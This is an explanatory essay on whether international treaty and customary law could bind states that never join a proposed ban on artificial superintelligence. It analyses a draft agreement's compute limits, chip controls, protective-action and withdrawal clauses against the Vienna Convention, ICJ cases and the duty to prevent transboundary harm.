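# Can international law impose an AI prohibition on states that never agreed to it?

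## What a ban on superintelligence would ask of states outside it

A ban on superintelligence is a proposed rule of international law under which governments would stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its advocates want the rule to hold in every country, which is hard to achieve because a treaty binds only its parties, the states that consent to it. Any other state is a non-party, and a non-party that continues AI work the treaty forbids is a holdout state. What the parties may lawfully do about a holdout depends on law developed for other problems, including nuclear weapons, cross-border pollution, shipping, trade and war.

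### Why one holdout could matter

The demand for worldwide coverage rests on the claim that a misaligned superintelligence would plausibly cause human extinction wherever it was built. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make this claim in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and argue that nobody knows how to align such a system with human interests. If they are right, a ban can fail completely even if nearly every state keeps it. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by the United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere, would gain perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up. These are rough figures from 2025, and they concede that nobody knows how far the most advanced AI systems then were from superintelligence.

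Scher and colleagues compare a ban on superintelligence with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the NPT and acquired nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, withdrew and acquired them too. The treaty still generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states low. Scher and colleagues think that standard of success is too lenient for superintelligence, because they think even one built by a non-signatory would be about as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange.

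Anyone who expects developers to learn to control such systems, or who doubts that a latecomer could build one at all, has less reason to accept this. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, and a few firms control the supply. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC needs. With those firms inside the coalition, a holdout would have to rely on chips that it already owned, could smuggle or could learn to make. The advocates answer that the number of chips a holdout needs keeps falling. By the estimate they cite, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year, or by a factor of 27 in three years. The parties could forbid that research at home but not in a holdout's laboratories.

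UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who is outside the movement for a ban, has supported part of the argument. He told a press conference on 16 September 2026 that isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied voluntary pauses would not address the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

### No treaty yet

As of December 2026, no treaty bans superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills to ban it in the United States and the United Kingdom. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports on a US bill of 23 September that would make the ban permanent and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. Even if such bills pass, they would not restrict a foreign government's own AI programme.

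The most prominent international initiative is milder than a ban. On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres called on UN member states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent and credible oversight, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Speaking to reporters at the close of the summit, he asked only that states "begin discussions", according to the UN News text on allAfrica (2026). The framework he proposed would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot manage these alone. The next day he made the case to the Security Council and also asked for common baselines for frontier systems,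 as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported.

None of this amounts to a ban, and Guterres said in Bridgetown that he did not want to stop innovation. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the one-year target. The AFP reporter thought international regulation of AI was "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead.

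### The draft agreement

Governments have not negotiated a ban on superintelligence, so the most useful text to compare with existing law is an example treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, published one in November 2025. Scher and colleagues, of the institute's Technical Governance Team, wrote its fifteen articles and commentary. No state has adopted the treaty, and they acknowledge that the political will does not exist.

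The United States and China would lead the agreement as the only initial members of its Executive Council, which would approve inspections and appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body. The Council would decide by consensus, so either country could veto its decisions. Other countries may join the agreement, and the Council may grow, but the text guarantees them no seat. A government may therefore hesitate to sign for a reason unrelated to AI, because two foreign powers would administer the rules and could change them. Where delay poses a security risk, the head of the Technical Body could change the main thresholds immediately, for thirty days at a time before the Council has to approve.

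Those thresholds measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. The draft agreement forbids any training run above 10^24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must report the run in advance, hand over its code and data for review, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The Technical Body may then monitor the run and order a pause. Runs below 10^22 need no approval. The ceiling is 10^23 for further training of models that predate the agreement.

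These are low limits. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 x 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the ceiling. MIRI's *Summary*, a short guide to the text, says that by 2025 developers had trained some 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP. The drafters would have preferred to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limited computation instead.

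The draft agreement relies on chips for enforcement and measures them against Nvidia's H100, an AI chip rated at 990 trillion operations a second. Parties must place every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. They must also restrict research that would greatly reduce the cost of training or make it much easier to cheat.

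### How the draft agreement treats non-parties

A state that never joins owes none of these duties. Several articles nonetheless concern it directly.

Under Article I, each party must assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures by other parties to dissuade and prevent ASI development in non-party states. The article also gives parties the right to own or operate AI chips that could lead to ASI if unsupervised, and denies non-parties such access "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". Under the law of treaties, this denial can work only as a promise among the parties about what they will sell and tolerate, even though it is worded like a rule for non-parties.

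Under Article VI, sales of AI chips between parties are presumed approved, while sales of AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-parties are presumed denied. Parties also need the Technical Body's authorisation to sell non-parties advanced chips unrelated to AI. Non-parties could still use chips in a party's data centre over the internet, under monitoring, though Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition might end this access too. They intend the sales rules to encourage countries to join, since a country that wants a large stock of AI chips can get one by signing. Article X encourages but does not require parties to monitor non-party countries for dangerous AI work.

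Article XII, the draft's harshest provision for outside states, authorises "Protective Actions" against any state, "whether a Party or a non-Party", on credible evidence that the state is developing artificial superintelligence or imminently intends to. These actions may include cyber sabotage, seizure of chip clusters, and military strikes that disable or destroy AI hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council should come first, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". The acting party must publish its reasons and stop once the threat has ended, and the Executive Council reviews its actions.

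This article is hard on non-parties in two ways. First, under Article II, unauthorised AI development beyond the training limits is presumed to be an attempt to build ASI, whatever the developer says it is for. Second, the parties agree among themselves not to treat a proper Protective Action as a provocation or an act of aggression, but a non-party targeted by one has not agreed to this. Whether the UN Charter's rules on self-defence could justify the action against a non-party is a separate and disputed question.

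A state that withdrew from the treaty would not regain its freedom of action. As MIRI describes it, Article XV requires twelve months' notice, during which the Council and the Technical Body may take steps to ensure that the departing state keeps no capacity to pursue ASI, and the state must cooperate. After withdrawal, the state would still be exposed to Protective Actions, because Article XII covers non-parties.

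### Where international law comes from

There is no world legislature that could impose these requirements on every state. Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, which hears disputes between states, contains the standard list of the sources of international law. The Court applies treaties, customary international law and general principles of law, and uses judicial decisions and the writings of scholars to help determine what the rules are.

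Customary international law consists of unwritten rules that bind states generally. A customary rule forms through general practice that states accept as law. This acceptance, called opinio juris, is the belief that a practice is legally required or permitted, not merely convenient. A state that openly and consistently rejects a rule while it is forming is called a persistent objector and is not bound by it. General principles are notions common to national legal systems, such as good faith, and they rarely decide a large dispute alone.

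The requirement of consent rests on sovereign equality, which Article 2(1) of the UN Charter sets down as the basis of the organisation. States have the same legal standing however much they differ in power, so none can make law for another. Even if the United States and China controlled most of the world's AI chips between them, they would have no more authority to legislate for a small country than it has to legislate for them. A treaty therefore binds only the states that consent to it, and the ICJ can decide a case only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction.

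However, a state's consent can come from an older, more general agreement. Every UN member accepted the Charter when it joined, including Chapter VII, which lets the Security Council order sanctions or authorise force against threats to the peace. Members accepted that power even if they had never heard of superintelligence at the time. Whether a holdout belongs to the UN therefore matters a great deal.

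According to an analysis in Just Security, an online law journal, most international rules are general or flexible enough to cover new technology, and the ICJ has held that the prohibition on the use of force applies to all weapons, whatever technology they use. A state that does not join the draft agreement can therefore still owe other states duties that affect its AI work.

### Three questions that need separate answers

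People arguing about states that have not joined a ban tend to merge three questions: whether the ban binds those states, whether other states may press them to comply, and whether other states may use force against them.

India's nuclear programme shows that a state can face pressure over a treaty it never joined. India was not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its 1974 nuclear test did not breach it. Exporting countries were still free to stop selling India nuclear technology, and they formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate such restrictions. Retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act such as ending aid, does not require the other state to have done anything wrong, so a government can resort to it out of dislike alone.

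Whether the ban binds a holdout still matters, because it determines how much pressure other states can lawfully apply. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that the law permits in response to another state's earlier breach. Suppose a party to the ban owes the holdout free passage for its goods under a trade treaty. If the holdout has broken a rule that the party can invoke, the party may be able to suspend that passage. If the holdout has broken no rule, the party needs an exception within the trade treaty, or the suspension would breach that treaty.

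Whether states may use force against a holdout is a separate legal question from whether the ban binds it. The UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. A holdout could therefore violate a binding ban without giving any state the right to bomb its data centres. It could also face lawful force without breaking any treaty, if the Council found a threat to the peace and authorised an operation. Article XII of the draft agreement blurs this distinction by placing visa bans, sanctions and air strikes on a single scale of escalation, as if using the milder measures gave a state the right to use the harsher ones.

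### A case to test the law against

A hypothetical UN member state has never signed the draft agreement and has neither attacked nor threatened anyone. It imports 20,000 AI chips, installs them in one data centre and announces that it will train a large general-purpose model. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, the chips would cost about $625 million, which many governments could afford. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably locate data centres half that size, even without an announcement.

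Each chip sustains 4 x 10^14 FLOP per second. That is about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed, an allowance for the time that chips spend waiting for data and for one another. The rest is short:

- 20,000 chips x 4 x 10^14 = 8 x 10^18 FLOP per second for the whole cluster
- 10^25 / (8 x 10^18) = 1.25 million seconds, or about 14.5 days

In 14.5 days, the state completes a run ten times the size the draft agreement allows. The run passes the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations after 21 minutes and the ban threshold of 10^24 after about 35 hours. Under the drafters' own, more favourable assumptions of lower numerical precision and chips running at half their peak speed, it takes about six days.

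A training run of 10^25 FLOP would not necessarily produce anything like superintelligence. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model trained with more computation than that. But a developer with later algorithms would get a far more capable model from the same computation. The draft agreement would presume that the run was an attempt at ASI whatever it produced.

Any response therefore has to be judged on its speed as well as its legal validity. The draft agreement's deliberately short deadlines illustrate the problem.

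| Step in the draft agreement | Time allowed | Computation by the cluster in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a suspected site to inspectors | 24 hours | 7 x 10^23 FLOP |
| Acknowledging another party's concern | 36 hours | 1 x 10^24 FLOP |
| Answering that concern | 5 days | 3.5 x 10^24 FLOP |
| Declaring and consolidating large chip clusters | 120 days | 8.3 x 10^25 FLOP |
| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months | 2.5 x 10^26 FLOP |

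A party that received a complaint about such a cluster could cross the ban threshold before it had to acknowledge the complaint. None of these deadlines bind a state outside the treaty, and the procedures available against it in general international law are mostly slower. Cases before the ICJ commonly take years, and customary rules often take decades to form.

The 14.5 days begin only when the chips are running. Before that, the state has to find a seller, ship the chips, build or convert a data centre, and connect enough power to run it. This could take many months and leave traces at every stage. A coalition that waits for proof of a forbidden training run has about two weeks to act, but it would have much longer if it could lawfully act on the purchase or the shipment, though with weaker evidence of what the chips are for.

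## Why a treaty does not bind a state that never accepted it

A treaty does not change the rights or duties of states outside it. Lawyers express this rule with the Latin maxim *pacta tertiis nec nocent nec prosunt* ("agreements neither harm nor benefit third parties"). The maxim comes from Roman contract law, but the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) base the international rule on the sovereignty and independence of states. The Commission is the UN body of lawyers that drafts rules for governments to adopt. Its members disagreed about whether a treaty can by itself give an outside state a right, but they all agreed that it can never by itself impose an obligation on one.

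The maxim is overstated, because treaties often hurt outsiders. *International Treaties and Third States* (Schweisfurth, 1985) distinguishes a state's interests from its legal position. NATO was bad for Soviet security, and in 1951 the Soviet Union tried to discourage Turkey from joining, but it had no legal means of opposing the alliance. The International Coffee Agreement of 1983 required its members to limit coffee imports from non-members whenever quotas were in effect. This could reduce outsiders' sales, but it did not oblige them to export less.

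The chip rules in the draft agreement would work the same way. A state that refuses to join and is denied chips loses something valuable, but it has no legal complaint unless a seller owes it that trade under another treaty. It also acquires no duty to stop training AI.

### Articles 34 to 37 of the Vienna Convention

Governments turned the Commission's draft into the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which has been in force since 1980. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. That matters little here, because the rule that a treaty does not bind states that never accepted it is also customary law.

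Article 34 contains the general rule: a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state, meaning any non-party, unless that state consents.

Under Article 35, a treaty provision creates an obligation for a third state only if the parties intend it to and the third state expressly accepts the obligation in writing. Staying silent or following a rule for years therefore does not count as acceptance under this article. The Commission's 1966 draft required only express acceptance, and the final text added the requirement that it be in writing.

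The Commission explained that an outside state's acceptance of a treaty duty amounts to a second, collateral agreement with the parties. The state can therefore take on one duty and stay outside the rest of the treaty. For example, it could promise in writing to keep its training runs below 10^24 FLOP without admitting American and Chinese inspectors or accepting the authority of the Executive Council.

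Article 36 sets a looser rule for rights. If the parties intend to give a third state a right, the law presumes that the state assents until it indicates otherwise. A state that uses the right must meet the conditions attached to it. A coalition might therefore offer non-parties monitored computing in its data centres, on condition that they do no large training runs at home. A government that wanted its own frontier model could still turn down the offer.

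Under Article 37, once a third state has accepted an obligation, neither that state nor the treaty's parties can revoke or modify it alone, unless they agreed otherwise. This would prevent a non-party from dropping its promise when a better algorithm came along, and would also prevent the coalition from tightening that promise. The Coalition Technical Body can lower the training ceiling for parties, but a non-party that had accepted a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would keep that ceiling unless it had agreed in advance to follow later changes.

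None of these articles stops a treaty rule from becoming binding on outsiders as customary law, which Article 38 leaves open.

### The cases

In the *Island of Palmas* arbitration of 1928, the United States, as Spain's successor, claimed a small island between the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. It argued in part that Spain's treaties with other powers had recognised Spanish title to the island. According to the Commission, the arbitrator, Max Huber, held that those treaties could not bind the Netherlands or even alter an incomplete Dutch title.

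The *Free Zones* case between France and Switzerland concerned French districts near Geneva that old treaties had placed outside the French customs line. To end this arrangement, France relied on Article 435 of the Treaty of Versailles, which described the old treaties as out of date. Switzerland was not a party to Versailles, but it had seen the article in advance and told France in a note of 5 May 1919 that it could acquiesce on certain conditions, while expressly refusing to agree to abolish the zones. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, held that Article 435 bound Switzerland only to the extent that the note accepted it. A court would probably read a holdout state's partial or grudging acceptance of an AI prohibition just as narrowly.

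The same rule prevents a state from relying on a treaty it is not a party to. In *Certain German Interests in Polish Upper Silesia* (1926), Poland invoked the armistice of 1918 and a later protocol to challenge Germany's disposal of a nitrate factory. The Permanent Court held that Poland could not rely on either agreement because it was a party to neither, and a treaty makes law only between its parties.

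Broad membership or an important subject has not made a treaty binding on states outside it. The Permanent Court declined to apply the 1921 Barcelona Convention, a general treaty on international waterways, to Poland, which was not a party. According to the Commission, the Court took the same position on the Covenant of the League of Nations, the founding treaty of a body created to keep the peace.

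The judgment closest to an AI ban came in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The United States had complained that Nicaragua was arming itself excessively and that this proved its aggressive intent. The International Court of Justice (1986) found it irrelevant whether the complaint was true, because international law has no rules limiting a sovereign state's level of armaments except those the state has accepted "by treaty or otherwise". The court held that this principle applies to all states without exception.

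The holdout's lawyers would quote this passage to argue that if a state may accumulate missiles until it accepts a limit on them, a treaty among other states can hardly limit its general-purpose computers. The coalition's lawyers could reply that the words "or otherwise" leave room for customary law, and that the Court was discussing how much a state may possess, not the harm it may let cross its borders. Neither reply makes the draft agreement itself binding on the holdout.

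### Treaties said to bind everyone

Supporters of a ban may feel that a treaty meant to prevent human extinction deserves an exception. Some Soviet lawyers made a similar case for the Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the NPT. Schweisfurth reports that they argued these treaties bound non-parties because the treaties were important for peace, because non-parties could otherwise defeat their purpose, and because they contained generally recognised principles.

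Schweisfurth accepts the first two points as policy but denies that either can create a legal duty. As for the third, a principle that already binds everyone gets its force from custom or from another treaty. That force does not extend to the new details, so even a universal duty to avoid catastrophic harm would not make a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP binding on every state. Soviet opinion was itself divided, and A. N. Talalaev objected that the theory would justify forcing rules on states against their will.

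A narrower theory, about what lawyers call objective regimes, has more support. These are treaty arrangements that give a place a special status, such as neutrality, demilitarisation or free passage for ships, and other states then respect that status. The usual modern example is the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which reserves the continent for peaceful purposes.

Some members of the International Law Commission wanted a separate article on treaties that create objective regimes, meaning regimes that affect all states. Others agreed that these treaties could affect all states but thought this happened through custom or through the ordinary rule on offering rights to states outside a treaty. The Commission left the article out because a rule that treaties can create such regimes directly seemed unlikely to win general acceptance. It thought the articles on rights and on custom went as far as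 was then possible.

The best precedent for the theory concerns the Aaland Islands in the Baltic. In 1856, after the Crimean War, Russia promised Britain and France not to fortify them. Finland later became independent of Russia with the islands in its territory, and in 1920 a committee of jurists advising the League of Nations concluded that Finland had to keep the promise. The committee also thought that Sweden, which had not signed in 1856, could insist that Finland keep it.

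Schweisfurth, relying on a study by Philippe Cahier, finds the idea of an objective regime in only two episodes of state practice, the Aaland Islands and Namibia. Cahier explains the first by state succession, since Finland took over Russian territory with an obligation already attached to it. Sweden, the real outsider, gained a benefit and had no burden imposed on it. The case is therefore weak authority for binding a holdout, which has inherited no such obligation.

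Lawyers still disagree about whether and how a treaty can affect states that are not parties to it. In a study that Schweisfurth discusses, Eckart Klein found no treaty that binds all states solely by its own force, but he thought that other states sometimes grant a treaty's parties the power to settle a matter for everyone. Schweisfurth answers that granting that power is a form of consent. A chapter titled *Treaties Establishing Objective Regimes* goes further than either, arguing that such treaties may affect non-party states even when they do not embody customary law.

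Even the broadest version of the doctrine of objective regimes would not extend an AI ban to data centres in a state that never accepted it. Objective regimes fix the status of a particular area, and Schweisfurth points out that states cannot create one without the agreement of the area's sovereign. A regime for the Panama Canal, for example, would need Panama's agreement. An AI ban would regulate activity inside the non-consenting state's own territory, so it would need that state's agreement too.

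### Article 2(6) of the UN Charter and aggressor states

Article 2(6) of the UN Charter requires the UN to ensure that non-members act in accordance with its principles, so far as peace and security make this necessary. Lawyers occasionally cite it as a treaty duty imposed on non-members. Schweisfurth reads it as a duty of the UN alone, which fits the wording. The dispute has little practical importance now that nearly every state, including the hypothetical holdout, is a member.

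The provision is still a useful model because it commits an organisation to act towards outsiders without binding them. Similarly, the supervisory board under the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs could request estimates and explanations from governments outside the convention and call on them to adopt remedial measures, but the convention did not oblige them to comply. Article X of the draft agreement lets the Executive Council request information from non-parties, which would also be free to refuse.

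Article 75 of the Vienna Convention comes closer to a real exception. It leaves intact any treaty obligation that an aggressor state may incur through measures taken against its aggression in conformity with the UN Charter. Two members of the International Law Commission, Grigory Tunkin and Manfred Lachs, suggested it with the Allied agreements on defeated Germany in mind, especially the Potsdam Agreement of 1945.

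Schweisfurth doubts that even Potsdam is an example. He argues that the Allies committed only themselves to a common policy, and that Germany's duties came from the law of occupation and its responsibility for the war. Schweisfurth was a West German lawyer writing soon after the Soviet Union had invoked Potsdam against his country's rearmament, so the argument also suited his government. But the text supports it, because it records the principles of a coordinated Allied policy towards Germany. Cahier adds that an aggressor that belongs to the UN has already consented, through the Charter, to measures taken under it.

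The article does not apply to a state that has not attacked anyone. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression concerns the use of armed force, and training a model is not a use of armed force. The parties could agree to define it as aggression, but that definition would bind only them.

### How a state can be brought to consent

The simplest way for a holdout to consent is to join. If it objects to the Executive Council or to foreign inspectors, it can instead accept specific duties in writing under Article 35. Scher and colleagues suggest a variant for Taiwan, whose disputed status makes membership difficult. Taiwan would treat an AI agreement as it treats the NPT. It is not a party to the NPT but has said that it considers itself bound by that treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic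 Energy Agency (IAEA).

A government can also bind itself by a public promise. France never joined the Test Ban Treaty, but in 1974 the ICJ held that French statements announcing an end to atmospheric nuclear tests were legally binding, because France had intended them to be. A head of government who announces that the country will never train AI models above a certain size may therefore create a legal duty without signing anything. Much would depend on the wording, and a hedged statement of present policy would probably not be enough.

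The coalition may press a government to consent, but the law limits the means. Before the League of Nations, a treaty was valid even if one side had extracted it by war. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it was procured by the threat or use of force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. The International Law Commission already considered this existing law in 1966. Some jurists had objected that the rule would be ineffective, since a threat that makes a state sign a treaty will also make it comply. The Commission thought the UN provided the framework to make the rule effective.

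A treaty obtained by unlawful force is void, meaning that it has no effect from the start and later acquiescence does not repair it. A defrauded state, by contrast, can choose whether to invoke the fraud. If a coerced state still wants the arrangement once the threat has gone, it must in effect conclude a new treaty. If the threat brought only one state into a treaty with many parties, that state's consent is void, but the treaty remains valid among the others.

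This creates a difficulty for Article XII of the draft agreement, which exposes non-parties to air strikes and sabotage. Suppose a reluctant government joins because it fears a strike on its data centre, and a new government later wants to leave without waiting twelve months. The new government could argue that its country was never a party. The argument fails if the threatened strike would have been lawful self-defence. Otherwise, the government could challenge the accession, but it would still have to show that the threat caused its country to consent. A coalition that wants dependable signatures would therefore do better not to use military threats to recruit members.

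Some members of the Commission wanted Article 52 to cover forms of pressure other than force, such as a threat to strangle a country's economy. The majority confined the article to force in violation of the Charter and left its exact scope to be settled by later practice. At the Vienna conference, nineteen states proposed an amendment to broaden the article but eventually withdrew it. The conference instead adopted a declaration condemning military, political and economic coercion in the making of treaties. The declaration is part of the conference's Final Act, not of the Convention.

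On the prevailing view, a state's signature is valid even if it signed to buy chips or escape sanctions. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice noted that a state need not keep trading if it does not want to, unless a treaty or another legal obligation requires it. Governments that see chip denial as coercion can cite the 1969 declaration against economic coercion in treaty-making, but it has not changed the test of validity.

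Deceit is a greater risk to the coalition than hard bargaining. Under Article 49, a state may escape a treaty if another negotiating state induced it to sign by fraud. A leading AI power that exaggerated secret test results to frighten a holdout into joining would give the holdout a way out.

### What a state still owes after it withdraws

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a state that consents to a treaty can later leave it on the treaty's own terms or with the agreement of all the parties. The NPT lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

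North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In March 1993, after the IAEA demanded a special inspection, it gave notice of withdrawal, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that only one day of the original notice period remained. Other governments questioned whether a state can suspend and resume a notice period in this way, and the parties to the NPT have never formally settled North Korea's status under the treaty. Its inspection agreement with the IAEA applied only while it was a party to the NPT, so a valid withdrawal would end both. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The UN then imposed sanctions under the UN Charter, to which North Korea was still a party.

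Article XV of the draft agreement borrows the NPT's "supreme interests" wording. A state that withdraws must give twelve months' notice, and during that period it must move its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to places under Council-approved control or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond those they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses.

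Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, a state that withdraws from a treaty has no further duty to perform it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Withdrawal does not affect rights, obligations or legal situations that the parties created by carrying out the treaty before the withdrawal took effect. Under Article 43, the state also keeps any duty it has under international law independently of the treaty.

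| Duty in the draft agreement | During the notice year | After exit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep training runs within the limits | Applies | Ends |
| Remove or disable large chip clusters | Applies | Completed removals stand, and an earlier refusal remains a breach |
| Cooperate with those certifying the loss of capacity | Applies | Ends, except for claims over earlier breaches |
| Accept exposure to Protective Actions | Applies | Disputed |

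A state that has surrendered its clusters cannot demand them back merely because it has left the agreement. A state that spent the year hiding its clusters would still be responsible for the breach, and the remaining parties could argue that it must give up the chips to remedy it, even after leaving. However, Article XV does not bar a former party from acquiring chips again, so one that found a willing seller a year later could build a new cluster without breaking the agreement. Negotiators could close this gap by extending the training and chip limits for, say, ten years after withdrawal, since Article 70 lets a treaty keep obligations in force after a party leaves.

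Article XV keeps a state exposed to Protective Actions after it withdraws, and this exposure is harder to classify. The coalition would argue that the state accepted it in writing when it joined, so it cannot complain as a state that never signed could. The former party would answer that Article XII's promise not to treat Protective Actions as aggression applies to "Parties", and that it is no longer one. It would add that the ban on force is a peremptory norm, which states cannot contract out of by treaty. The Commission called the Charter's law on force a conspicuous example of such a norm.

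Scher and colleagues also mention physical barriers to withdrawal, which do not depend on how Article 70 is interpreted. The United States and China could install switches that let each shut down the other's clusters. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Important data centres could be located in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner withdrew. Each option requires more trust from a state when it joins, so fewer states may join.

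### The holdout with 20,000 chips

The hypothetical holdout state has not signed the draft agreement, accepted any duty under it in writing or promised to stay below its threshold, so a training run above 10^24 FLOP would not breach the agreement. A court hearing a complaint by the holdout would have no reason to apply Article II's presumption about the purpose of such a run, and would expect evidence of what the state was doing.

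The parties can waive many of their rights against one another. If China disabled an American cluster in a proper Protective Action, Article XII would oblige the United States not to retaliate or impose sanctions over it, subject to any limits that peremptory norms place on such a waiver.

The holdout has not waived any of its existing rights. Its protection against force and intervention comes from the UN Charter and customary law, and its trading rights come from whatever trade treaties it has made. The parties to the ban cannot cancel these rights by agreement among themselves, just as Spain's treaties could not reduce the Dutch claim to Palmas. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention, if one state has joined two treaties and another has joined only one of them, the treaty they share governs their dealings. A coalition member that owes the holdout market access therefore still owes it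 after signing the ban, unless the trade treaty contains an exception. A member with a pact to defend the holdout would be in a worse position, because the ban would require it to tolerate another party's strike on the data centre, while the pact might require it to help resist.

Schweisfurth notes that when a state makes a treaty that conflicts with an earlier one, the later treaty is valid, but making it can be a wrongful act towards the state's partner in the earlier treaty. Before joining a ban, governments would therefore need to check their existing treaties with states likely to stay out, and renegotiate or end any that conflict with the ban.

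Article XII could also endanger the whole agreement. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when states conclude it, and Article 44 does not allow them to remove only the offending clause. If Article XII authorised force that the Charter forbids, a holdout or a disaffected party could argue that the chip controls and training limits are void too. The drafters could partly answer that the article invokes the Charter's right of self-defence, so a court could read it as permitting only what that right permits. It would be safer to state this limit expressly or put the military provisions in a separate treaty.

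## Duties to prevent harm that already bind every state

A state that stays out of a ban is still bound by customary international law, which requires every state to try to stop activities on its territory from seriously harming other states. Courts and arbitrators developed this duty in disputes over smelter fumes, sea mines and pulp mills. If the duty also covers large AI training runs, the hypothetical state with 20,000 chips already has some obligation to the coalition, though it is much less demanding than those the draft agreement places on its parties.

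### From smelter fumes to the climate

The International Court of Justice's 2025 advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* traces the duty to prevent harm to the *Trail Smelter* arbitration between the United States and Canada. Fumes from a smelter in British Columbia were damaging farms and forests in Washington State. In 1941 the tribunal ruled that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. It required "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. The tribunal made the smelter limit its emissions but did not close it.

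The *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed more than forty sailors. The International Court of Justice found that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. It held that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". That principle is broad and not limited to pollution, which makes the case a helpful precedent for AI, but Albania was liable because it knew of a definite danger.

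In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina objected to mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them. The Court held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities on its territory that cause significant damage to another state's environment. This duty of due diligence requires the state to make proper efforts but not to guarantee the result. A state that fails to assess a project's possible effects across the border has not made proper efforts. Uruguay had broken its treaty duties to notify and negotiate with Argentina, but the Court found no unlawful pollution and did not order Uruguay to dismantle the mill that was already running.

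When the General Assembly asked about greenhouse gases, the Court held that the duty applies to global environmental concerns, including the climate, even though every state contributes to the problem and no single source causes it. The Court rejected some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct harm from one country to another. Governments and other courts give an advisory opinion great weight as a statement of the law, although it does not bind states by itself.

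### States outside the climate treaties

The Court also found that states that have not joined the climate treaties have the same customary duties as all other states. If such a state cooperates with the parties as fully as a party would, this may in some instances be enough to fulfil those duties. If it does not, it has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies comply with customary law. The Court added that states do not have to conclude treaties, but they must make good-faith efforts towards some form of collective action.

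A coalition would like to tell an AI holdout the same thing, that it may stay outside the ban but must then show it is being just as careful. The comparison is weaker than it looks because nearly every state has joined the climate treaties, and the Court relied on states' general practice under them to work out what customary law requires. The draft AI agreement has no parties, so there is no practice under it. Even if twenty governments adopted it, a court would have little reason to make other states justify their conduct against its terms. Whether a ban could build up enough practice to become customary law is a separate question.

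Scientists also don't agree about the risk of extinction from AI as they do about the risk from climate change. The Court called the standard of due diligence for the climate "stringent" because the risk is "indisputably established", and it relied on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt to AI development that could last decades, acknowledge that experts differ on how hard the alignment problem is and how likely catastrophe is.

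### From the environment to AI

A holdout's lawyers would first argue that the duty covers only environmental harm, because nearly all the Court's modern statements of it use the word "environment". The climate opinion would apply to emissions from the holdout's data centre, but the coalition is not worried about those.

The coalition could answer that the Court has long understood the environment to include the living space and health of human beings, "including generations unborn". It could also cite the International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), a set of articles with commentary that covers all lawful activities that risk causing significant cross-border harm "through their physical consequences". The commentary includes harm to persons and property as well as to the environment. The Commission chose not to list specific activities,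 partly because fast-evolving technology would soon make a list out of date. It meant to include "ultra-hazardous" activities, whose dangers rarely materialise but are grave when they do. Many people who fear superintelligence describe it in similar terms.

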